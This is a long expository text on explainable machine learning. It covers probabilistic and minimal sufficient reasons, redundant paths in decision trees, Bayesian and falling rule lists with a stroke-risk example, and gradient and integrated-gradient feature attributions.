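A strict guarantee may need many conditions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people could keep about seven separate items in mind but reason about only four or five that interact. In their made-up loan example, a strict reason for an approval has six conditions, including the age of the account, citizenship and length of employment. But 98% of applicants who meet just two conditions, an income of at least $65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, would be approved.

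A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability, usually written δ (delta), rather than for every completion. Setting δ = 1 gives the strict definition. The table shows the probabilities for (1,0,1,1) if all completions are equally likely.

| Values held fixed | Completions with output 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| x1 = 1 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
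| x1 = 1, x3 = 1 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

With δ at 60%, "she has a steady income" becomes a minimal reason for the approval, although her income made no difference to it. A steady income helps applicants in general because many of them also have low debts, but this applicant's debts are not low. The probabilistic definition therefore allows irrelevant reasons again. A high δ reduces this risk, and for f anything above 75% leaves only the house and the guarantor. For a larger function, it is hard to know in advance how high δ needs to be.

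The table also shows that adding a true fact can lower the probability, which falls from 75% to 50% when we add her high debts to her income and house. This can't happen with strict sufficient reasons, which remain sufficient however many features we add. Bassan and colleagues proved that the problem disappears when we average the probability over all inputs, as in a global explanation. But an applicant wants to know about her own case, which the average doesn't describe.

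All of these figures depend on which inputs we count as likely. Koriche and colleagues let the user give more probability to inputs close to the applicant's. If each unfixed feature of (1,0,1,1) has a one in ten chance of flipping, the output stays at 1 about 83% of the time when no features are fixed. Fixing her income adds only about 0.2 percentage points, which reflects its irrelevance much better. But with δ at 80%, the minimal reason would now contain no features, because 83% already exceeds that threshold.

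Koriche and colleagues also extend the approach to models that output a number. If a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, the explanation might be that her low debt ratio subtracted 3 percentage points and her short credit history added 11. A set of features alone could not show that one lowered the rate and the other raised it.

### Too many reasons

A decision can also have very many minimal sufficient reasons. Take the version of f with ten pairs of features, and an applicant who has none of the twenty advantages. To guarantee the refusal, we have to fix one missing advantage from each pair. We can do this in 1,024 ways, and each way is a minimal sufficient reason. Some of these reasons have no feature in common, and they all have ten features, so choosing the smallest doesn't help. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the number of reasons can grow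 exponentially even for quite shallow trees, and concludes that a single reason is not informative enough.

If a lender gave this applicant only one of the 1,024 reasons, it would be telling the truth, but she might wrongly conclude that the other ten features did not count against her. The lender could also pick the reason that suited it best.

One remedy is to summarise all the minimal sufficient reasons together. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of them, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For (1,0,1,1), x3 and x4 are necessary and the other features are irrelevant. For (1,1,1,1), all four features are relevant and none is necessary.

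Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons with "or" into what they call the complete reason. It can be short even when there are many reasons. For the applicant with no advantages, the 1,024 reasons reduce to the statement that she lacks at least one advantage in each of the ten pairs. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when there is a single minimal sufficient reason. The lender can therefore say it approved (1,0,1,1) because she has a house and a guarantor, but it can't make such a statement about (1,1,1,1), who would have qualified on either pair. This rule is stricter than ordinary speech, but it would prevent a lender from presenting one reason among many as the only one.

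### Inputs that cannot occur

A strict sufficient reason must hold for every combination of features, including those that never occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of a company that uses a classifier to shortlist computer science graduates. The classifier shortlists a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic, and the only minimal sufficient reason lists all three facts. But the school requires probability for the artificial intelligence course, so "took artificial intelligence but not logic" is enough.

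They leave the classifier's output undefined for impossible inputs, so that those inputs can't count against a reason. They prove that for every reason under the original definition, their definition gives one that is at least as short. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) shows that the hitting-set relationship still holds when background knowledge is added in this way.

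Suppose our lender accepts guarantors only from applicants who own a house. The guarantor alone is then both the minimal sufficient reason for (1,0,1,1) and the only minimal contrastive explanation. Gorji and Rubin would count the house as redundant information. That is reasonable for a reader who knows the lender's rule, but an applicant who doesn't would not learn from this explanation that her house mattered.

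For images or free text, nobody can write down rules that separate possible inputs from impossible ones. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. A set of pixels might guarantee "zero" for every real handwritten zero or one, yet fail as an explanation because the classifier labels some image of a cat with the same pixels "one". Their definitions use a second model to decide which inputs are realistic, and ignore the rest. Recognising realistic images can be much harder than telling a zero from a one, and the guarantee may fail for a real input that the second model wrongly dismisses, so the user has to trust both models.

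For neural networks, a common alternative is to require a reason to hold only for inputs close to the original, as *FAME* (2026) does. This avoids the need for a second model, but the result depends on how large a change is allowed. If only one feature of (1,1,1,1) can change at a time, the output is always 1, so the minimal sufficient reason is the empty set. If two can change, each minimal reason is again a pair of features.

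## Does the path through a decision tree explain its prediction?

People who call decision trees interpretable usually have the paths in mind. To explain an output, they follow the input from the root to a leaf and list the tests along the way. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) notes that researchers have widely taken this view for granted for at least two decades.

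The path does guarantee the output, because any other input that passes the same tests ends at the same leaf. The conditions on a path are therefore always a sufficient reason, though not always a minimal one. The path for (1,0,1,1) has two irrelevant conditions, and it is not the only path in the tree for f that could be shorter. The table shows all seven paths in the tree.

| Path | Output | Conditions that suffice | Inputs on this path |
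|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | both | 4 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | x2 = 0, x4 = 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | x1 = 0, x4 = 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | both | 4 |

Five of the seven paths are redundant, meaning they contain at least one unnecessary condition, and half of the sixteen inputs follow one of those five. Pruning can't fix this, because no tree that computes f exactly has fewer than seven leaves.

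The gap can be much larger. Izza and colleagues proved that if we extend f to n features, as (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) and so on, a tree that cannot be pruned may have a path with all n features even though a minimal sufficient reason has only two. With twenty features, an applicant might have only the first advantage in each of the first nine pairs but both in the last. A tree that tests the pairs in order would check all twenty features before approving her, although the last pair alone guarantees her approval.

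A tree that tested the last pair first would give this applicant a short path, but a different applicant would then get the long one. For some functions, every tree has a path with unnecessary tests. The 2022 paper proves this for "x1 or x2 or ... or xm". Whichever feature the root tests, a value of 1 settles the output, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. So some path must go through m - 1 zeros before it reaches a 1, even though that 1 alone is enough to determine the output.

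A tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a minimal sufficient reason. This is true of a tree for "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1", because you need both values to determine the output. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions are like this, and that we should expect redundant paths in practice.

### Removing the unnecessary conditions

A short procedure reduces any path to a minimal sufficient reason. We free one feature at a time, which means letting it take any value, and check whether the input could now reach a leaf of another class. If it could, the feature has to stay in the reason. If not, we drop the feature and leave it free for the rest of the procedure. For (1,0,1,1), starting from the deepest test:

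1. Free x4. If x4 is 0, the input reaches a leaf with output 0, so x4 = 1 stays.
2. Free x3. If x3 is 0, the input again reaches a leaf with output 0, so x3 = 1 stays.
3. Free x2. If x2 is 1, the input reaches a leaf with output 1. No leaf with output 0 is within reach, so we drop x2.
4. Free x1 as well. The branch for x1 = 0 is now open, but x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 lead to output 1 there too, so we drop x1.

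Once we drop a feature, we have to leave it free while we test the others. Take the applicant with all four advantages, (1,1,1,1). No single change alters her result, so if we restored each feature after testing it, we would drop all four and end up with an empty reason, which guarantees nothing. The correct procedure stops at one of her two pairs, and the order in which we free the features determines which.

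Her path contains only x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so a search limited to the path would never find her other reason, the house and the guarantor. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish reasons restricted to the path from unrestricted ones. The restriction helps when features are numbers, because the reason can then use the tree's thresholds. In a tree that predicts reoffending, for example, the reason can be that the defendant is between 18 and 25, whereas a reason built from his own values would be that he is 20.

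Each check takes at most one walk through the tree, so the total work grows roughly with the size of the tree times the number of features, which is polynomial time. Trying every combination of values would double the time with each extra yes-or-no feature.

Contrastive explanations are just as easy to find. For each leaf of another class, we list the features on which its path conflicts with the applicant. For (1,0,1,1), the four leaves with output 0 give {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x3} and {x4}. Since {x1, x3} contains {x3} and {x1, x4} contains {x4}, the minimal contrastive explanations are {x3} and {x4}.

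### How common are redundant paths?

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. They used ITI, an established tree learner, with pruning switched on, and a package for optimal trees from the company Interpretable AI, limited to a depth of six tests. On average, 46.9% of the paths in the ITI trees and 32.1% in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant.

They also measured how much of the feature space these paths cover, as we did above by counting inputs. The average was 37.7% for ITI and 20.1% for Interpretable AI, and the worst case was 98%. Two ITI trees reached 98%, and one of them, for a dataset called spect, has only eight leaves. On average, 65% of the conditions on that tree's redundant paths were unnecessary.

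The 98% is a share of all possible combinations of feature values, including combinations that never occur, so it does not measure how many real cases would get a redundant explanation. The results also varied a lot. On the pendigits dataset, the Interpretable AI tree had no redundant paths. On a typical dataset, about a quarter of the conditions on a redundant path were unnecessary, or one or two out of six.

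Paths in deep trees are more redundant. In one ITI tree from the 2022 paper, a path had 40 tests, while its minimal reasons contained five or six features. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the redundancy, because a deep path can test the same feature several times with different thresholds.

The same paper examined 24 trees printed in textbooks and other publications, and every one had at least one redundant path. One of the trees predicts whether someone will read or skip a message in a discussion. If the message is short, continues an existing thread and has a known author, the prediction is "reads". But the tree also predicts "reads" for every short message that starts a new thread, so knowing that the message is short and has a known author is enough to determine the prediction.

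Izza and colleagues conclude from these results that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their own procedure weakens that conclusion, because it can quickly compute short reasons even when a tree's paths are long. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

### What the path records

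One could defend the path as a true record of the procedure that was never meant to be a minimal reason. The program did test this applicant's income and debts before anything else. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) make the distinction behind this defense in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, where they write that a tree corresponds both to a classifier and to a particular way of evaluating it.

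The path shows which tests the program ran and their results. An auditor needs this to check that the lender's software applied the tree correctly. A minimal sufficient reason identifies which facts about the applicant guaranteed the result. If the applicant asks why she was approved, she probably wants to know those facts. She could easily misread the path as a list of them, and might conclude that her high debts had helped.

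The path is also less informative than it looks, because the order of the tests is often arbitrary. McTavish and colleagues describe two trees for "x1 and x2", one that tests x1 first and one that tests x2 first. The trees always make the same prediction, but by a common measure of feature importance, x1 is twice as important as x2 in one tree and half as important in the other.

Following the path can even prevent a prediction when the available facts are enough to determine it. Suppose the lender has lost the record of an applicant's income. The tree for f tests income first, so the program can't get past the root, even if the applicant has a house and a guarantor and would be approved whatever her income. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by rewriting a tree as a minimal "or" of "and" groups for each class, which removes the order of the tests. For the output 1, the tree for f becomes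 the formula for f. When they deleted each feature value with a 50% chance in four datasets, their method could make a prediction, without guessing missing values, for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path.

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove that the method McTavish and colleagues use to find the minimal formula takes exponential time on some trees. They also show that polynomial-time algorithms that work directly on the tree can find short reasons, make predictions when values are missing, and decide whether two trees compute the same function, so the formula is unnecessary for these tasks.

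### Greedy and optimal trees

Perhaps better training could produce trees with fewer unnecessary tests. Most tree-learning programs, including CART from 1984, are greedy. At the root, they choose the test that best separates the classes, then they split the data and repeat this on each part without revisiting earlier choices. This is fast, but it can miss tests that are only useful together. For example, if the class depends on whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and all four combinations are equally common, neither test separates the classes on its own. A greedy program may then start with an irrelevant feature that happens to separate them slightly better in the data.

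An optimal learner searches for the tree that scores best overall, usually on accuracy, while limiting or penalizing its size. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, but programs can now handle datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the B applies to CART rather than to trees in general, because CART may have missed trees that were both small and accurate.

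Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to whether researchers had put the same depth limit on both kinds. In its tests on 109 real datasets, optimal trees were on average smaller and more accurate. Without a depth limit, greedy trees could match or beat their accuracy, but only by growing much larger, and more data did not close the gap in size. The main benefit of optimal learning is therefore a smaller tree with about the same accuracy. This matters for explanation because people tend to rate trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable, according to research cited in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025).

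But a small tree can have redundant paths, as the tree for f does. Izza and colleagues checked four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for optimal sparse trees (accurate trees with few leaves). Between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One tree classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe. On one of its paths, the tests show that x holds both right-hand corners but not the centre or either left-hand corner. The two right-hand corners alone guarantee the tree's prediction. Such redundancy is possible because optimal learners minimise errors and leaves, which doesn't require every condition on every path to be necessary.

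### When the data change slightly

Trees are also unstable, meaning a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe a hospital that trains a tree on a small dataset and retrains it as more patients arrive. The new tree may look quite different, and a physician who had learned to trust the old one may not accept it.

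Breiman attributed this kind of instability to the large number of models that perform almost equally well. When many models have nearly the same score, a few new records can change which one is best. McTavish and colleagues counted the trees that score close to the best on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison. Even after they limited the depth to three and removed trees with pointless final splits, they found an average of 3,913. These trees computed only 2,135 different functions, which means that many were different versions of the same classifier.

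It therefore matters whether retraining changes the function or only the tree. In our example, one extra record could break the tie at the root in favour of x3. The path for the applicant (1,0,1,1) would then get shorter, although no applicant's decision would change. Her minimal sufficient reason would stay the same, which is a good argument for giving applicants that reason instead of the path.

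If the function changes too, the reasons may change with it. Each tree's reasons would still be correct about that tree, but a physician would have little basis for treating either set as facts about patients. Bertsimas and Digalakis similarly doubt that a model that changes vastly with slightly different data can teach us anything trustworthy about the underlying problem.

Bertsimas and Digalakis report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) found that noise in the training data reduced the accuracy of optimal and greedy trees in similar ways. Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, gives steadier predictions but leaves no single path to read.

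Bertsimas and Digalakis instead keep a single tree and choose it partly for its stability. They measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths and comparing the ranges and classes, then look for the most stable trees in a collection. Across six medical case studies, this made the trees 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. Their measure compares structure, so it would treat the tree for f that starts with x1 as different from the one that starts with x3. That suits a physician who has to memorize the tree, but it overstates the change for a patient who only wants to know the reason for one prediction.

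## What does a Bayesian rule list explain?

Treating a single model as the explanation seems risky if a small change in the data can replace one good tree with another. Letham and colleagues' method for Bayesian rule lists estimates the probability of each of a vast number of lists, given the data, before picking one to show people.

Letham and colleagues mainly applied Bayesian rule lists to predicting stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Doctors often estimate these patients' risk of stroke with a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to use but learned from data.

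### How the method builds a list

First, a program collects candidate conditions by searching the data for every combination of features that is common enough and short enough. The stroke study set the minimum frequency at 10% and the maximum length at two features, which left about 2,200 candidates, such as "hemiplegia and age over 60" (hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body). Apart from age limits, the candidates mention only what is in a patient's record, such as diabetes, and never what is absent. A list can therefore reflect absence only through the order of its rules.

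The second step is to set a prior, which is the probability of each list before anyone looks at the outcomes. It uses two Poisson distributions, cut off where the candidates run out:

```
probability of m rules in the list      proportional to  λ^m / m!
probability of c conditions in a rule   proportional to  η^c / c!
```

Here λ (lambda) is roughly the number of rules the user expects, and η (eta) the number of conditions per rule. All candidates with the same number of conditions are equally probable. With λ = 3, as in the stroke study, a length of three rules is about 4.4 times as probable as a length of six. The gap between a particular three-rule list and a particular six-rule list is far larger, because the probability of length six is divided among many more lists.

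Letham and colleagues chose λ = 3 and η = 1 to get a list about as complex as CHADS2. The list is short partly because of this choice, so its length doesn't show that stroke depends on only a few things. The prior was centered on three rules, but the data can outweigh it, and the published list has six.

The third step is to compare each list with the outcomes. Every rule has an unknown risk, and with a uniform prior all values from 0% to 100% are equally probable at first. If a rule covers N patients and s of them had a stroke, the estimate is:

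```
estimated risk = (s + 1) / (N + 2)
```

With 15 strokes among 60 patients, the estimated stroke risk is 16/62, or 25.8%, slightly above the raw 25%. The prior acts like adding two imaginary patients, one with a stroke and one without. The 95% credible interval runs from about 16% to 37%. With 150 strokes among 600 patients, it would narrow to about 22% to 29%. The Dirichlet-multinomial model extends this to any number of outcomes by adding one imaginary patient per outcome.

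The same model measures how well a list sorts the patients. Averaging over the unknown risk gives each rule, including the default at the end, a score of

```
s! × (N - s)! / (N + 1)!
```

and the list's likelihood is the product of these scores. Take four patients, two of whom had strokes. If one rule covers all four, the score is 1/30. If two rules separate the stroke patients from the others, the product is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is better. If each rule gets one patient of each kind, it is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, which is worse than having a single rule. A useless rule therefore lowers a list's score even before the prior counts against it.

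A list's posterior probability, its probability given the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Nobody can calculate it for every list, since 2,200 candidates make more than 10^20 lists of six rules. The program instead samples lists, starting with a random one and repeatedly proposing to move, add or remove a rule. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable and sometimes accepts others, so that in the long run it visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. Most runs in the stroke study needed 50,000 steps.

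Letham and colleagues could not average the sampled lists like numbers, so they calculated the lists' average length and average number of conditions per rule, then took the most probable list of about that size. They preferred this to the most probable list overall, which might be much shorter than a typical one.

The method was also tested on data for which a true rule list exists. On data generated from random five-rule lists, the lists it sampled came closer to the true list as the number of cases grew from 100 to 5,000. On finished games of tic-tac-toe, it found the eight ways for X to win and classified every test game correctly, while CART classified 90% correctly. The stroke study had no true list to recover, because strokes are not generated by a rule list.

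### Reading the stroke list

The published list estimates the risk of a stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. In slightly simplified wording, it is:

```
if hemiplegia and age over 60             58.9%  (53.8%-63.8%)
else if cerebrovascular disorder          47.8%  (44.8%-50.7%)
else if transient ischaemic attack        23.8%  (19.5%-28.4%)
else if blocked or narrowed carotid
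        artery, without infarction        15.8%  (12.2%-19.6%)
else if altered state of consciousness
        and age over 60                   16.0%  (12.2%-20.2%)
else if age 70 or under                    4.6%  (3.9%-5.4%)
else                                       8.7%  (7.9%-9.6%)
```

A transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke", and a cerebrovascular disorder here indicates an earlier stroke. The third line gives the risk only for mini-stroke patients who matched neither of the first two lines, because each "else if" applies only when all the earlier conditions are false. A patient with both a mini-stroke and a cerebrovascular disorder has an estimated risk of 47.8%.

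The last line has no condition, yet it depends on six facts. The patient is over 70 and has no record of hemiplegia, a cerebrovascular disorder, a mini-stroke, a blocked or narrowed carotid artery, or an altered state of consciousness. Changing any of these would move her to another line with a different risk, so all six belong to the minimal sufficient reason for the 8.7% estimate. If her doctor wanted to know only why the estimate is below 10%, her age would not be needed, because the last two lines both give estimates below 10%.

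Negating a condition with two parts is harder, because the first condition fails if the patient has no hemiplegia or is 60 or younger. Consider a 55-year-old with hemiplegia and none of the other listed diagnoses. He meets no condition before "age 70 or under", so he gets 4.6%, the lowest risk in the list. A doctor would have good reason to doubt that figure, because it is an average over everyone who reached that line, most of whom probably had no hemiplegia.

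Longer lists make such misreadings easier. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) searched for the most probable list under the same model and made the computation more than a hundred times faster. One of its lists has 18 rules and uses census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The fifteenth rule gives husbands a probability of 12.6%, and it applies only to husbands whom no earlier rule covers. Earlier rules cover married people with a high school diploma, some college or a degree, and give them probabilities of up to 75%, so 12.6% is not the figure for married men in general.

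Readers can also easily misread a factor's absence from a list. High blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure each earn a point in CHADS2, but none of them appears in the stroke list. This model's estimates therefore don't depend on them, but they may still affect the risk of stroke, and another list that fits the data equally well might include them.

### Which conditions can a reader leave out?

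If a list outputs classes instead of probabilities, the reader can ignore earlier rules that predict the same class as the rule that applied. In *No silver bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a way to extract a reason by hand. The reason combines all the conditions of the rule that applied with the first condition the case fails in each earlier rule that predicts a different class.

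This method gives a minimal reason for all sixteen inputs to the rule list for f, whereas the path in the tree was redundant for half of them. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), the second rule applied, and the first can be ignored because it also predicts 1, so the reason is x3 = 1 and x4 = 1. An applicant with no advantages gets the default prediction, and the method picks x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 as the reason. A Bayesian rule list loses much of this benefit because nearly every rule has a different probability, so the reader has to exclude all the earlier ones.

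Other lists are less convenient even when they output classes. *No silver bullet* gives an example whose first four rules are:

```
if x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 then 1
else if x2 = 1 and x4 = 1 and x6 = 1 then 0
else if x1 = 0 and x3 = 1 then 1
else if x4 = 1 and x6 = 1 then 0
```

For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1), the second rule applies and the output is 0. Its three conditions are not a sufficient reason, because the first rule would apply instead if x1 and x3 were both 1. Adding x3 = 0 blocks the first rule and makes the reason sufficient, but x2 = 1 is then unnecessary, because the fourth rule would still give 0 if x2 were 0. The minimal reason is therefore x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1. To find it, a reader has to look at the rules both before and after the one that applied.

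Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured this redundancy in lists from CN2, an older rule-learning program. They extracted a reason for each case by the manual method, then used a solver to remove redundant conditions. On the worst dataset, the solver removed about half of the conditions on average, compared with about 60% for one set of decision trees. It removed 80% or more for some individual cases, but on many datasets some reasons had no redundant conditions. The checks took a small fraction of a second per case. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even models people call interpretable need computed explanations, and they conjecture that every fixed manual method will leave redundant conditions on some list.

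If the rules were unordered, a reader could interpret each one separately, but two rules that predict different classes might apply to the same case, or no rule might apply. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compared unordered rule sets with ordered lists by the size of the models and of their explanations. Unordered sets did better when the models had to fit the training data perfectly, but ordered lists did better when the models could trade some accuracy for brevity.

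### Uncertainty about the risk and about the list

The interval beside each risk in the stroke list reflects only uncertainty about the risk among the patients that line covers, taking the list as given. It doesn't account for the possibility that another list, with different groups, would fit the data as well or better.

Rule lists trained on mostly the same data can give the same customer very different predictions. Yang and colleagues predicted which customers would leave a telephone company, and published lists from three training runs, any two of which shared eight-ninths of their data. For a customer who pays month by month with electronic checks, has had fibre-optic internet for more than a year, and has both online security and online backup, the three lists give a 22%, 43% and 48% chance of leaving. A credible interval around the 22% would shrink as the company collected data on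 more customers like those in her group, but it would not take the other two lists into account.

The reasons differ too. In the first list she reaches the default, so the reason is that none of the rules applied to her. In the second the reason is her fibre connection and monthly contract, and in the third it is her fibre connection and electronic checks. Yang and colleagues observe that lists from different runs generally differ but often use similar rules. Letham and colleagues found considerable overlap among their stroke lists, and suggest that rule lists may be more stable than trees in practice.

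### One list or all of them?

The full posterior does take the other lists into account, because the program predicts by averaging the risks that the sampled lists give a patient. Letham and colleagues compared this with the single list on 12,586 patients from a Medicaid database, of whom 14% had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis. The data included 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and gender. The researchers divided the patients into five parts, or folds. For each fold, they trained the models on the other four and tested them on that one.

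The table gives the average AUC, the measure also used in the pneumonia project. Here, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke above a randomly chosen patient who did not.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rule lists, full posterior | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Bayesian rule list, single list | 0.756 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
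| CART | 0.704 |

The single list clearly beat CHADS2 and also beat a newer version of the score with more risk factors, which reached 0.677. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because its training and test patients came from the same database, while the developers of CHADS2 calibrated it on a different group of 1,733 people. However, CART had the same advantage and still did worse than CHADS2.

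Using the full posterior raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, enough to match the random forest. Letham and colleagues also recommend it to anyone who needs predictions that stay stable when the data change slightly. But they concede that the resulting classifier is no longer interpretable.

As a compromise, they propose to predict with the posterior and show the user several lists as example explanations. Each list would then be a surrogate for the model that made the prediction. If the telephone company simply averaged its three lists, the customer's chance of leaving would be about 38%. None of the lists gives that figure, and the first would differ from it by 16 percentage points.

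A doctor can still learn more from several lists than from one. If they all put an earlier stroke near the top, she has better grounds for thinking that the prediction depends on it. If they give different predictions for a patient, she learns that the choice of list matters, which the credible intervals would have hidden. But it matters who selects the lists, since a few similar ones could make the model look more certain than it is. Many lists usually fit about equally well, which Letham and colleagues welcome because it gives users a choice. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a search guaranteed to find every near-optimal list up to a chosen length.

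### Optimal lists and falling lists

Sampling cannot prove that a list is the best one possible. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* with a program called CORELS. It scores a list by its errors on the training data plus a penalty for length. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit on how good a score any completion could reach, and discards the list if that limit is worse than the best score found so far. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably optimal.

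On the COMPAS data, CORELS produced a list of three rules that predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the list predicts no new arrest. The list was about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS tool. All three rules predict the same class, so their order doesn't matter and a reader can read each one separately.

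The certificate means that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a better score on the training data. Other lists may score almost as well but give different reasons for the prediction about a defendant. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are predictive, not causal, so the list doesn't show that being a 19-year-old man causes anyone to reoffend.

Exact search becomes impractical on very large datasets. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, search using only a random sample of the data. The resulting list is guaranteed to be close to optimal if an accurate list exists. Their method was up to a hundred times faster than exact methods. It also produced rules more similar to those of the optimal list than faster, less rigorous methods did, which matters if people will read the rules as reasons.

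To make rule lists easier to read, *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2014) requires the risk to fall from each line to the next. In its list for breast tumours, the first line gives patients aged 60 or over with an irregularly shaped tumour an 85% risk of malignancy. The second line gives 78%, the third 69%, and the default at the end 10%. A doctor whose patient matches neither of the first two lines can stop there and know that the model's estimate is at most 69%. A doctor can't do this with the stroke list, because the risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0% in the middle and from 4.6% to 8.7% at the end. Wang and Rudin found that the requirement sometimes reduced accuracy, but generally not by much.

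A falling list gives the shortest reasons for high-risk patients, while the reason for a low-risk patient still includes not meeting any of the earlier conditions. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) let the list branch where this improves the predictions enough to outweigh a penalty. Their program returns all the near-optimal falling trees within set limits, so that doctors can compare them instead of criticising one model at a time. In tests, the trees needed fewer questions to identify high-risk cases than other methods did, with similar or better accuracy. But risk only has to fall along each path, so a doctor can no longer tell which of two patients on different branches is at higher risk just by seeing who reached a leaf first.

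## What do feature attributions say about a neural network's output?

A deep network has only weights, often millions of them, which a doctor can't read the way they can read the conditions in a rule list. People who want to explain one of the network's outputs often settle for a score for each input feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the methods that produce such scores and concluded that all of them depend on assumptions. Each method requires choices, such as what to compare the input with, that readers of the scores rarely see.

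Every method requires the user to choose a number F to explain. In the network for f, F could be the final output, which is 0 or 1, or the sum h1 + h2, which the network compares with 0.5. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), who has a steady income, high debts, a house and a guarantor, both numbers are 1.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the slope of F at the input:

```
score of feature i = ∂F/∂xi, at the input x
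```

A program runs the network forwards to compute F, then works back through the layers to compute the slopes for all features at once. A score of 2 means that a tiny increase in the feature would raise F by about twice that amount.

The slopes of the 0/1 output are nearly always zero, because a tiny change in an input almost never crosses the threshold, so it is better to use the sum h1 + h2. For our applicant, the slope of this sum is 1 for both x3 and x4. The slope for x1 and x2 is undefined because x1 + x2 - 1 is exactly 0, where relu has a corner. A small increase in either feature would raise h1, but a small decrease would leave it unchanged. Software usually takes the slope there as zero, which gives the scores (0, 0, 1, 1).

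In this model x2 is either 0 or 1, so nobody can have slightly lower debts. If she paid hers off, the sum would rise from 1 to 2, even though x2 has a score of 0. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a gradient as a linear model fitted to a domain of size zero. A gradient can be exactly right at that point and still poorly predict the effect of any change a person could make.

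### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, measures the slopes along a whole line instead of at one point. The user chooses a baseline b, which is an input to compare with, such as a black image or a row of zeros. The program moves in a straight line from b to x, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

```
score of feature i = (xi - bi) × ∫ ∂F/∂xi (b + t(x - b)) dt,   t from 0 to 1
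```

The line from the all-zero baseline to our applicant consists of the points (t, 0, t, t). Along it, h1 is relu(t - 1), which stays at zero, and h2 is relu(2t - 1), which starts to rise halfway. The output therefore has a slope of 1 with respect to x3 and x4 over the second half of the line, and the scores are (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

The scores always add up to F(x) - F(b), a property called completeness. Here that difference is 1. The house's score means that it accounts for half of the rise in h1 + h2 between an applicant with no advantages and this one, if all the features change together at a steady rate.

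The scores, and the claim they support, depend on the baseline. Compared with an applicant who has all four advantages, ours differs only in her debts, and the scores are (0, -1, 0, 0). If the baseline is instead applicant (1, 0, 0, 1), who has no house, the scores are (0, 0, 1, 0). A feature that has the same value in both inputs always gets zero. The baseline serves as van Fraassen's contrast class, so a user who accepts a program's default baseline has not chosen which question the scores answer.

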